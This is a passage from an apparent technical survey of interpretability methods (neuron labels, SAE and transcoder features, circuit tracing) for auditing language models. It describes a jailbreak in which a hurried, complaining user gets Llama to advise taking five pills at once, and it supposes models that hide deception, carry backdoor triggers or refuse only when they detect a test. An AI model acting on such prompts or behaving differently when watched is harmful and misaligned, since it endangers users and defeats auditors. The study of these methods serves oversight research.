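On 100 random neurons, the automated labels averaged 0.61. A human expert, who could revise his labels to raise their scores, averaged 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-2 labels had averaged 0.15. Some of the improvement came from the judge, which Choi and colleagues had trained on labels much like the ones it was scoring. With an ordinary language model as judge, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the expert's. The two projects also used different models and text, so the scores don't show exactly how much the labels improved. Still, poor descriptions were probably part of the reason neurons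 had a reputation for being hard to name.

Choi and colleagues did not run the same test on features. They argued that well-labelled neurons were already useful for understanding a model and did not require training a dictionary. But they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

### How the choice of text decides the result

These two studies give very different impressions of the neurons in nearly the same Llama model. The better describer may explain some of the difference, but the tests also used different text. Paulo and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, while Choi and colleagues scored most of their labels on the 20 excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly and five random ones.

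In an invented example, a neuron's strongest tenth of activations all occur on legal text, and the rest are split evenly between legal text and recipes. A describer who sees only the strongest examples will call it a neuron for legal text, and that label will score very well on another set of top excerpts. On a test of 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth, a judge using the label will correctly predict the ten strongest and half of the other 90, for a total of 55, and miss 45 recipes. If the test also includes 100 inactive excerpts and the judge gets them all right, the accuracy is 155 out of 200, or 78%. That looks respectable next to the scores in the table, but an auditor who trusted the label would be wrong about almost half of the text that activates the neuron.

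A describer that saw the full range might write "legal text or recipes" and score 100%. So a high score shows that the label is accurate, but the neuron may still have two unrelated meanings. Similarly, from the top examples for a feature in Gemma 2 9B, the describer labelled the feature as the concept of a buffer, which scored 74% on detection. From a wider sample, the describer produced a label that scored 93% and covered buffers and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy.

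A wider sample can also make a label worse. For another feature, the describer used the top examples to write a label about food and leftovers, which scored 89% on detection. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. On average, though, Paulo and colleagues found that wider sampling helped. The median fuzzing score was 77% with examples from every part of the range and 73% with only the top ones.

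Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activations because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples. The features they studied also fitted their explanations less well at weak activations, so features have this problem too. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder features suggests that it is worse for neurons.

What a unit seems to respond to also depends on the source of the text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied units in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. (The paper called these units neurons, though they are coordinates of the layer's output, not neurons inside an MLP block.) Unit 221 seemed to respond to song titles, but its top examples among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs. Many units showed a clear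 pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. The paper attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, the paper also proposed annotator error as a cause.

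Learned features can mislead in the same way. Anyone who labelled Dorrell's feature for islands and beaches from web text alone would not have known that it was also active in code.

### Testing a label on its own terms

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took each label literally and looked for counterexamples, a stricter test than relying on whatever examples a corpus happened to provide. They picked 300 neurons at random from the 0.6% in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted it. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

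Neurons activated on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not do better on the strict test (the correlation was −0.1).

They gave an example to show how a poor label gets a high score. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but its label claims both "2000" and "2001". The original simulation test used five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if "2001" happens to be in a random one. If a fraction p of excerpts contain it, the probability is

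1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

When "2001" is in one excerpt out of 1,000, the test has a 0.5% chance of catching the error.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", they would give the model the start of a sentence, "The year after 2023 is", and replace the neuron's activation with the one it had when the sentence named a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

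This test put neurons at a disadvantage because it counted any activation above zero, however weak, and changed one neuron at a time, although a concept may be spread over many. It also tested labels from 2023 and included no learned features, so it is better evidence against trusting simulation scores than in favour of features.

### High scores for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) raised a harder problem for features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from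 the trained models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still receives language as input. If each token has a fixed vector, the word "wolf" leaves a recognisable trace in the activations even after passing through random layers. An SAE can learn a feature that detects this trace, and the label "the word wolf" will predict that feature's activations very well. When Heap and colleagues checked this by giving a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, label scores fell almost to chance.

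The features from random models did differ in kind. For each feature, the researchers measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ,

where pᵥ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token v. H is zero for a feature that responds to only one token. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth. Label scores are blind to this difference. They reward a feature for "wolf" at least as much as a feature for threats, although only the second would tell an auditor that the model had learned something.

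There is a reasonable defence of the scores. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation, in that it preserves the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe this correctly. On this view, the label "the word wolf" is true, but its score does not measure what the model learned. They still consider the scores useful, but want researchers to routinely compare them with those from random models.

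Bricken and colleagues had already made such a comparison in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The dictionary for the shuffled model contained many features for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues also found clear differences in the smallest Pythia models, but the differences were smaller in larger models.

Bricken and colleagues' better argument concerns what features do. An SAE's training never uses the part of the model that comes after the activations it reads. If a feature is active on DNA sequences and also makes DNA tokens more likely to come next, that match must come from the model. Paulo and colleagues turned this idea into a score for labels that describe a feature's effects. They increase a feature's activation, let the model write, and compute

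S = E[log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | ordinary text)],

which measures how much more plausible a judge finds the label after reading the changed text. On this score, features from a trained dictionary clearly beat those from a random one. Some features with poor scores on ordinary labels also did well. One had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but increasing it made the model write words about reputation.

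An auditor should want evidence that a feature's label predicts both when the feature is active and what happens when she changes it. A label could predict when a feature is active equally well in a model that has learned nothing. If it also predicts the effects of changing the feature, she has some reason to think that the model uses the feature.

### What a bad label does to an audit

Bad labels do the most harm in discovery, where an auditor searches the labels first and looks at activations later, if at all. Suppose a unit is active when a magician hides a card and also when the model hides a mistake from its user. If the describer saw mostly examples about magicians, the label will be "magic tricks" and the auditor will skip the unit. If instead a unit labelled "deception" is also active on card games and detective novels, she may waste days investigating a model that was only helping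 someone plot a story.

The standard procedure makes such errors likely for the behaviours that auditors care about most. When Paulo and colleagues collected activations from 10 million tokens of web text, an average of 30% of the features in Gemma's large dictionary were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. A feature that responds to a rare backdoor trigger could easily be among them, leaving a describer few or no examples. The excerpts were also only 32 tokens long, so the describer could not see a pattern that develops over a long conversation. Most tests are also too easy because they compare text that activates the feature with random text that does not. When the random text is replaced with text that activates a similar feature, many labels fail to distinguish the two features. If deception has split into a dozen features, they may all have roughly the same label.

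Better methods of describing features may not make them easier to name. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an automated agent that could run its own experiments scored 82% on labelling SAE features, about the same as the standard procedure's 84%. Human experts scored 58%. The post presents these results as weak evidence that the features themselves may limit the scores, through faults such as splitting and absorption.

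An auditor who already has suspicious transcripts is in a better position. She can find the units that are active on them and write new labels for those units, using the suspicious transcripts and similar-looking harmless ones. She would then have to test the labels on fresh transcripts, because a pattern in a small set of examples can be misleading, as the song titles were in BERT.

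## Explaining a behaviour with circuits of neurons or features

A label describes one unit, but a model's answer usually depends on many. If a model has given dangerous advice, an auditor needs to know which units led to it and how they affected one another. Researchers call these units and the links between them a circuit. They have mostly built circuits from learned features, because they expected circuits of neurons to be too large to understand.

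### How researchers test a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers choose a number that measures the behaviour and score how much each neuron or feature contributes to it. They keep the k with the highest scores and ablate the rest, usually by replacing each activation with its average over a dataset. Then they run the model again and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

A common benchmark, from a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues, tests whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is". Harder sentences put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for the right verb form and the wrong one.

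Let m(M) be this difference for the full model, m(∅) with every unit ablated, m(C) with only the circuit left intact, and m(C̄) with only the circuit ablated. With each averaged over the test sentences, Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 but, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour should remain after the circuit is removed.

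Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. By both measures, this is a good circuit. But suppose the model has a second group of neurons that can produce the same behaviour. A circuit containing only the first group might still have a faithfulness of 0.9, but ablating it would leave m at perhaps 4.6, for a completeness of 0.9. If the behaviour were harmful, an auditor who looked only at faithfulness would think she had found its cause, but the behaviour would continue after she ablated the circuit.

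### The earlier case for features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each of their attribution graphs covers a single prompt and links its tokens to the features they activate, those features to later ones, and the last features to the possible next tokens.

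The graph is easy to calculate because the researchers hold some of the model's computations fixed. They keep the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values the model computed for that prompt, and they add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each feature's input, before its activation threshold, is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

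A = aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ measures how strongly t reads what s writes. If a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1. The full graph can have millions of links, so the researchers prune it. They could usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while explaining 20% less of the behaviour.

They also compared features with a baseline of neurons, in which they set every neuron below some activation threshold to zero. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer, and both did much better than the neurons on every measure, including reconstruction and automated interpretability scores.

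This is good evidence that strongly active neurons are a poor substitute for a whole MLP, but we can't infer much from it about how many neurons a particular behaviour needs. A weakly active neuron can decide the answer even when much more active neurons have no effect on it. Arora and colleagues point out that the obvious comparison was missing, which was to apply the same tracing method to neurons instead of features and choose the neurons by their contribution to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say their method would work with neurons and could still be useful.

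### A fairer test of neurons

Arora and colleagues ran this kind of comparison between neurons and features from publicly available SAEs, using the subject-verb benchmark and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four tasks, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested it on another 40 pairs. They let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as one more unit if its score was high enough. This favoured the SAEs, because the error can contain many things that the dictionary failed to separate.

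They made two changes to the usual method. The first was to measure neurons before the MLP's output projection. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, the baseline in earlier comparisons, were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons, probably because the projection spreads each neuron's effect over the whole width of the residual stream. If one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, a circuit may need hundreds of output coordinates to carry the same information.

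This change removed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features, but SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The remaining difference came from the method for scoring units. Most earlier work had used integrated gradients, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the average slope of m along the way:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · average of ∂m/∂v between v(x′) and v(x).

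Here x is the original sentence and x′ the one with the other subject. The average is necessary because the slope can change as v changes. Suppose m rises by 1 for each unit of v until v reaches 2 and then stays flat. Moving v from 0 to 10 raises m by 2. The slope at 10 is zero, so a score based on that point alone would be zero. The average slope is 0.2, which multiplied by the change of 10 gives the right score of 2. But estimating this average takes several passes through the model (ten in this experiment), and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

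The second change was to use RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass through the model. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear functions with linear ones that give the same outputs on the prompt. It holds constant the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's gate, so for most components the slope is the same everywhere and only has to be measured once.

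Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two numbers, σ(g) and u. Llama's gate function is σ(g) = g · s(g), where s lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats s as a constant, which makes the neuron's activation s · g · u. For simplicity, let s = 1, g = 2 and u = 3, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each input by its slope gives g a credit of 2 · 3 = 6 and u a credit of 3 · 2 = 6. These credits total 12, twice the activation, so RelP halves both. Without this rule, a path through five MLP blocks would get 2⁵ = 32 times the correct credit, and neurons on long paths would get far too much credit relative to the others.

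Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose which neurons go into the circuit. They measured the circuit's faithfulness in the original model, so a bad approximation would have lowered the result. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although Llama has 458,752 neurons at every token. Neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features from the MLP outputs.

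Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, and making the SAEs wider did not make their circuits much smaller. Neurons also did well when the circuit was chosen without the second sentence of each pair. This setup is closer to a real audit, because an auditor with a strange transcript often won't know which small change would have made the model behave normally.

These results remove the main objection to neuron circuits, at least for simple tasks. They also make using a dictionary harder to justify, since a neuron circuit needs no training and has no reconstruction error. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow, regular behaviour, and a circuit for deceiving a user could be far larger. RelP may not be much better than other methods generally. On a separate benchmark, where the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it tied with a simpler gradient method for the best average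 score.

The links between neurons were also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness. An auditor can perhaps inspect 200 neurons, but she can't follow 100,000 links without a way to group them.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether a neuron circuit could explain an answer in addition to reproducing it. They used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic researchers had already studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That earlier study used cross-layer transcoders and found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and Austin.

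In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers then picked out 23 that had particularly meaningful automated labels from Choi and colleagues. They sorted these into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The group names describe the individual neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is labelled "words ending in 'un'". An auditor could not infer from any one of these neurons that the model was representing Dallas or about to output "Austin", so the explanation works only at the level of the group.

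The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' names, as with the "Texas" group earlier. Five successes out of six is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers knew from the earlier study which groups to look for, chose the 23 neurons by hand, and picked a different multiplier for each group. The other 234 neurons may do something that the six groups don't explain.

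A cleaner test used one neuron, L23/N8079−, on all 50 questions in the set. The neuron is labelled as responding to "is" in text about state capitals. Turning it down changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This would be expected if the model first finds the state and this neuron then helps it get from the state to the capital. The two studies used different models and different units, so their agreement is also some evidence that the intermediate step is real.

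### Grouping neurons automatically

Sorting neurons by hand would take too long for most audits, and an auditor who already has a theory may choose the neurons that fit it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore automates the grouping and labelling.

For each neuron in the circuit, their system calculates which words in the prompt made it active and which next tokens it makes more or less likely. This can reveal things that aren't apparent from a neuron's top examples. After the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's activation were often not enough to explain it, so a description based only on nearby words would often miss the cause.

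ADAG then groups neurons that have both similar causes and similar effects. To score a pair, it sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is zero if either one is zero. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (−0.8). ADAG gives them a score of zero, while a plain average would give 0.05. This keeps the two neurons apart, which matters because steering them together could cancel their effects. Finally, language models write labels for each group and test how well the labels predict its causes and effects.

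On the Dallas question, the system produced a group called "Dallas Texas" without manual sorting. Setting the group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when ablated one at a time. A simpler method may be enough for the grouping. According to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model that read only the labels of the features or neurons found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

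ADAG's most useful test for safety used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The user complains that the model has been giving ridiculous advice, then says he is in a hurry, has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes tells him to take all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for about 150 variations of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then zeroed or doubled each group's activations and had another model judge 50 answers each time. Without any change, 28% of answers were harmful.

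| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers with the group at zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups give a plausible explanation. One responds to the word "pills" and steers the model towards safe advice, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes harmful advice more likely. Variations of the prompt support this, as harmful answers tended to be less common when the "pills" group contributed more (correlation −0.70) and more common when the "ridiculous" group did (0.71). Steering also did some general damage, with 21% of answers incoherent when the "pills" group was set to zero, compared with 5%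 normally.

The last two labels would have misled an auditor. From "medication safety deflection", she would expect the model to become more dangerous without that group, but the harmful answers disappeared. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. The 51-neuron group is also less promising than it appears from its 0%, because the researchers think it is responsible for following instructions in general. The system therefore found groups of neurons that control the harmful behaviour, but an auditor would have had to steer them to learn whether each group increased or reduced it. Rewording the prompt could also have revealed that "ridiculous" mattered, but not which neurons were involved.

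The study did not trace the same jailbreak with learned features, so it can't show whether neurons or features would have explained it better. Feature circuits also take a lot of manual work to analyse. *Circuit Oracle*, which automates the analysis of transcoder graphs by answering questions about them in ordinary language, estimates that one safety-relevant finding takes an expert hours to reach by hand.

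### When a transcoder skips a step

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model through different computations. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Larger dictionaries did not fix this mismatch and seemed to make it slightly worse.

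*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes one way in which the routes can differ. The paper uses a small network whose computation is known exactly. The network has four true-or-false inputs and calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Someone reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that the network solved the problem in one step.

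Training favours this shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to additional layers with little extra penalty. A common version of the sparsity penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features with the same activation, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total length of 4. The transcoder therefore reduces the penalty by doing as much as it can with early features.

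Something similar may happen in real language models. For Gemma 2 2B, graphs from one cross-layer transcoder traced nearly all of the answer to features in the first two layers, while graphs from single-layer transcoders spread the contributions over the whole model. The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations for how the model completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The single-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true computation in this case, so either explanation could be wrong.

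The shortcut would be a serious problem if the missing step was the one an auditor cared about. Suppose certain phrases in a prompt activate a feature that represents being tested, and this feature causes the model to refuse a harmful request. A cross-layer transcoder might connect the phrases directly to the refusal. The auditor would see an ordinary safety response and miss that the model refused only because it had recognised a test. Single-layer transcoders would be more likely to show the step, but their graphs have longer paths. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to answer had 3.7 links with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

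Other gaps in attribution graphs are easier to see because they appear as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with misspellings and random capital letters. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Neuron circuits avoid this problem because they have no error nodes.

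The two methods do share another limitation, because both hold attention patterns fixed. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed information moving from option B to the answer "B". It did not show how the model identified B (1945) as correct, because that depended on which positions it attended to. RelP would miss this too, so switching from features to neurons would not help.

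### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to have simple circuits, rather than looking for such circuits in an ordinary model. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many links as those from ordinary models with similar overall performance.

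Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. To close a string in Python, a model has to produce the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One circuit did this with nine links. A neuron in the first MLP block detected the opening quotation mark, and another had a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head used the first neuron to find the mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

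Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the complete model made this mistake when they tested it. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers had not used this failure to find the circuit.

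Training models with sparse weights is little help to an auditor who has to examine an existing model. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. The researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, but the results are preliminary.

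A replication with small models trained on simple stories found that searching for the smallest working circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this nonsensical rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

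The replication also found units whose meaning changed when the rest of the model was removed. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the reduced one. Other circuits gave the right pronoun on the kind of sentence used to find them, but the wrong one on other sentences that the full model handled well. The replication mostly set the missing units to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average activations, which may give more faithful circuits. Its criticism applies to the search method, so it leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

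A misleading circuit can get perfect scores. Suppose three neurons contribute 4, 3 and −3 to m, and m is zero when all three are ablated. The full model and a circuit containing only the first neuron both give m = 4. Ablating that neuron in the full model reduces m to 3 − 3 = 0. The circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, although it omits two neurons with large effects. If m measures how strongly the model favours a harmful answer, the third neuron may be a safeguard, and a prompt that switches it off would raise m from 4 to 7.

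Ranking neurons by score, as Arora and colleagues did, is less prone to this problem than searching for the smallest set that works. Ranking would find the neuron that contributes 3. But their rule for the Dallas question kept only neurons with large positive scores, so it would still have missed the safeguard.

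## Which learned features correspond to the model's own computation

A circuit of learned features explains a model only if the model computes something that corresponds to those features. Researchers have four main ways to check this. They can put the dictionary's output into the model and see whether its predictions change, compare how the dictionary and the original layer respond to a small change in the input, retrain the dictionary to see whether the same features appear again, or measure how far training moved a feature from its random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski did all four with transcoders. Much of the agreement they found between transcoders and models came from features that were close copies of single neurons.

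### Features that copy neurons

Transcoder features and neurons both read and write along fixed directions, so researchers can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so a value of 0.7 is too high to be due to chance.

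Shabalin and Piotrowski call feature f a neuron feature if, for the same neuron i,

cos(e_f, W_up⁽ⁱ⁾ ± W_gate⁽ⁱ⁾) > 0.7 and cos(d_f, ±W_down⁽ⁱ⁾) > 0.7.

Here e_f and d_f are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and W_down⁽ⁱ⁾ is the neuron's output vector. The signs are plus for the neuron's positive activations and minus for its negative ones. Some of the counts use a threshold of 0.6.

An earlier paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), found little overlap between transcoder features and neurons. It compared their output vectors in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 to any neuron, and 66% had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron. The comparison did not show whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or contained features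 that the model did not have.

That count weights every feature equally, but neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up between 4% and 31% of the dictionary but between 14% and 59% of all feature activations. They accounted for over half of activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half of the layers, their share of activations ranged from 10% to 46%, and in Gemma 3 4B it was close to zero in the earliest layers.

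Neuron features also made up 38% to 77% of the attribution graph features in the last third of the layers, depending on the transcoder and how heavily the researchers pruned the graphs. An auditor who uses a transcoder to trace a behaviour through those layers may therefore be studying mostly neurons without knowing it.

Some features, for example, track a token's position within a line of text. Earlier researchers had found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and linked them to its choice of line breaks. Of the eight clearest features of this kind at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron. On a looser definition that covered all layers, though, only 27 of 142 such features were neuron features.

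Neuron features are more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron.

### Putting the approximation into the model

A good reconstruction can still disturb the model's predictions, and a poor one can leave them alone. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 1) and later layers use only the first number. An approximation of (3, 0) has a squared error of 1 but does not affect the prediction. An approximation of (2.5, 1) has a squared error of only 0.25 but does affect it. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore measured the effect on predictions as well as the FVU. They used the KL divergence,

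KL = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the original model's probability for next token v and q(v) is the probability after the replacement. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

They compared transcoders with a simple replacement that kept the most active neurons at each token, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. This worked badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B the FVU was above 1, worse than always guessing the average output, probably because this model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. They then trained a linear correction for each layer, ŷ = Wy + b, where y is the output of the kept neurons. With the correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but still a higher FVU. A further correction that also used the layer's input lowered the FVU without improving the predictions. So some of what transcoders reconstruct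 seems not to affect the model's predictions.

This comparison favours neurons in two ways. The researchers trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. The correction also changes what each neuron writes to the stream, so the replacement no longer consists only of the model's own neurons. The result shows that the most active neurons carry most of the information needed for good predictions, but a transcoder trained with the same help might do as well. In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 units per token, some transcoders accounted for more of the answer than the pruned neurons did.

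### Comparing responses to small changes

An approximation can also match a layer's output on ordinary text while computing something different. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training text, and the layer outputs x₁ while the transcoder outputs x₂. The reconstruction is perfect on that text, but if an auditor changes only x₁, the layer's output changes and the transcoder's does not.

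Researchers can detect this with the Jacobian, a table of slopes ∂yₘ/∂xₙ that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In the example, the layer's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1). For a real transcoder at a given token, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features,

J = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ,

so it is easy to calculate for some features and leave out the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski then treated each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between the MLP's list and the transcoder's. In the example this is zero.

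In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The pattern was similar in the later layers of all six Gemma 3 transcoders tested this way, except for the last few.

Even 0.3 is low, so this transcoder is a poor guide to how the layer would respond to small changes in general. Pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers, as expected, because their Jacobian is a piece of the MLP's own. A feature that copies a neuron is also bound to have some similarity. The 0.05 for features without a matching neuron is therefore the most informative number. If these features had captured groups of neurons that work together, as they could have, their slopes should have resembled the layer's, but they mostly did not.

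The Jacobian is a first-order test, so it covers only tiny changes, while auditors usually make large ones, such as switching a feature off. Shabalin and Piotrowski switched features off in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder with about 131,000 features, 87 wrote in much the same directions as those neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that most resembled a neuron reduced it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

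They regard those 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training, but this doesn't quite fit the numbers, because removing all 87 should have left accuracy near 75% if the 24 did nothing. Perhaps the 24 matter only when the others are missing, which neither a Jacobian nor a separate ablation would reveal.

Another case study used neurons alone. The researchers provoked expressions of distress in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced these expressions and found 41 neurons with relevant activations. When they multiplied those neurons' output vectors by −4, the share of conversations that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change. The neurons clearly affect the behaviour, but the researchers ran no matching experiment on features, so the result doesn't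 show that neurons are the better choice.

### Training the dictionary again

A dictionary's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should still appear when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner.

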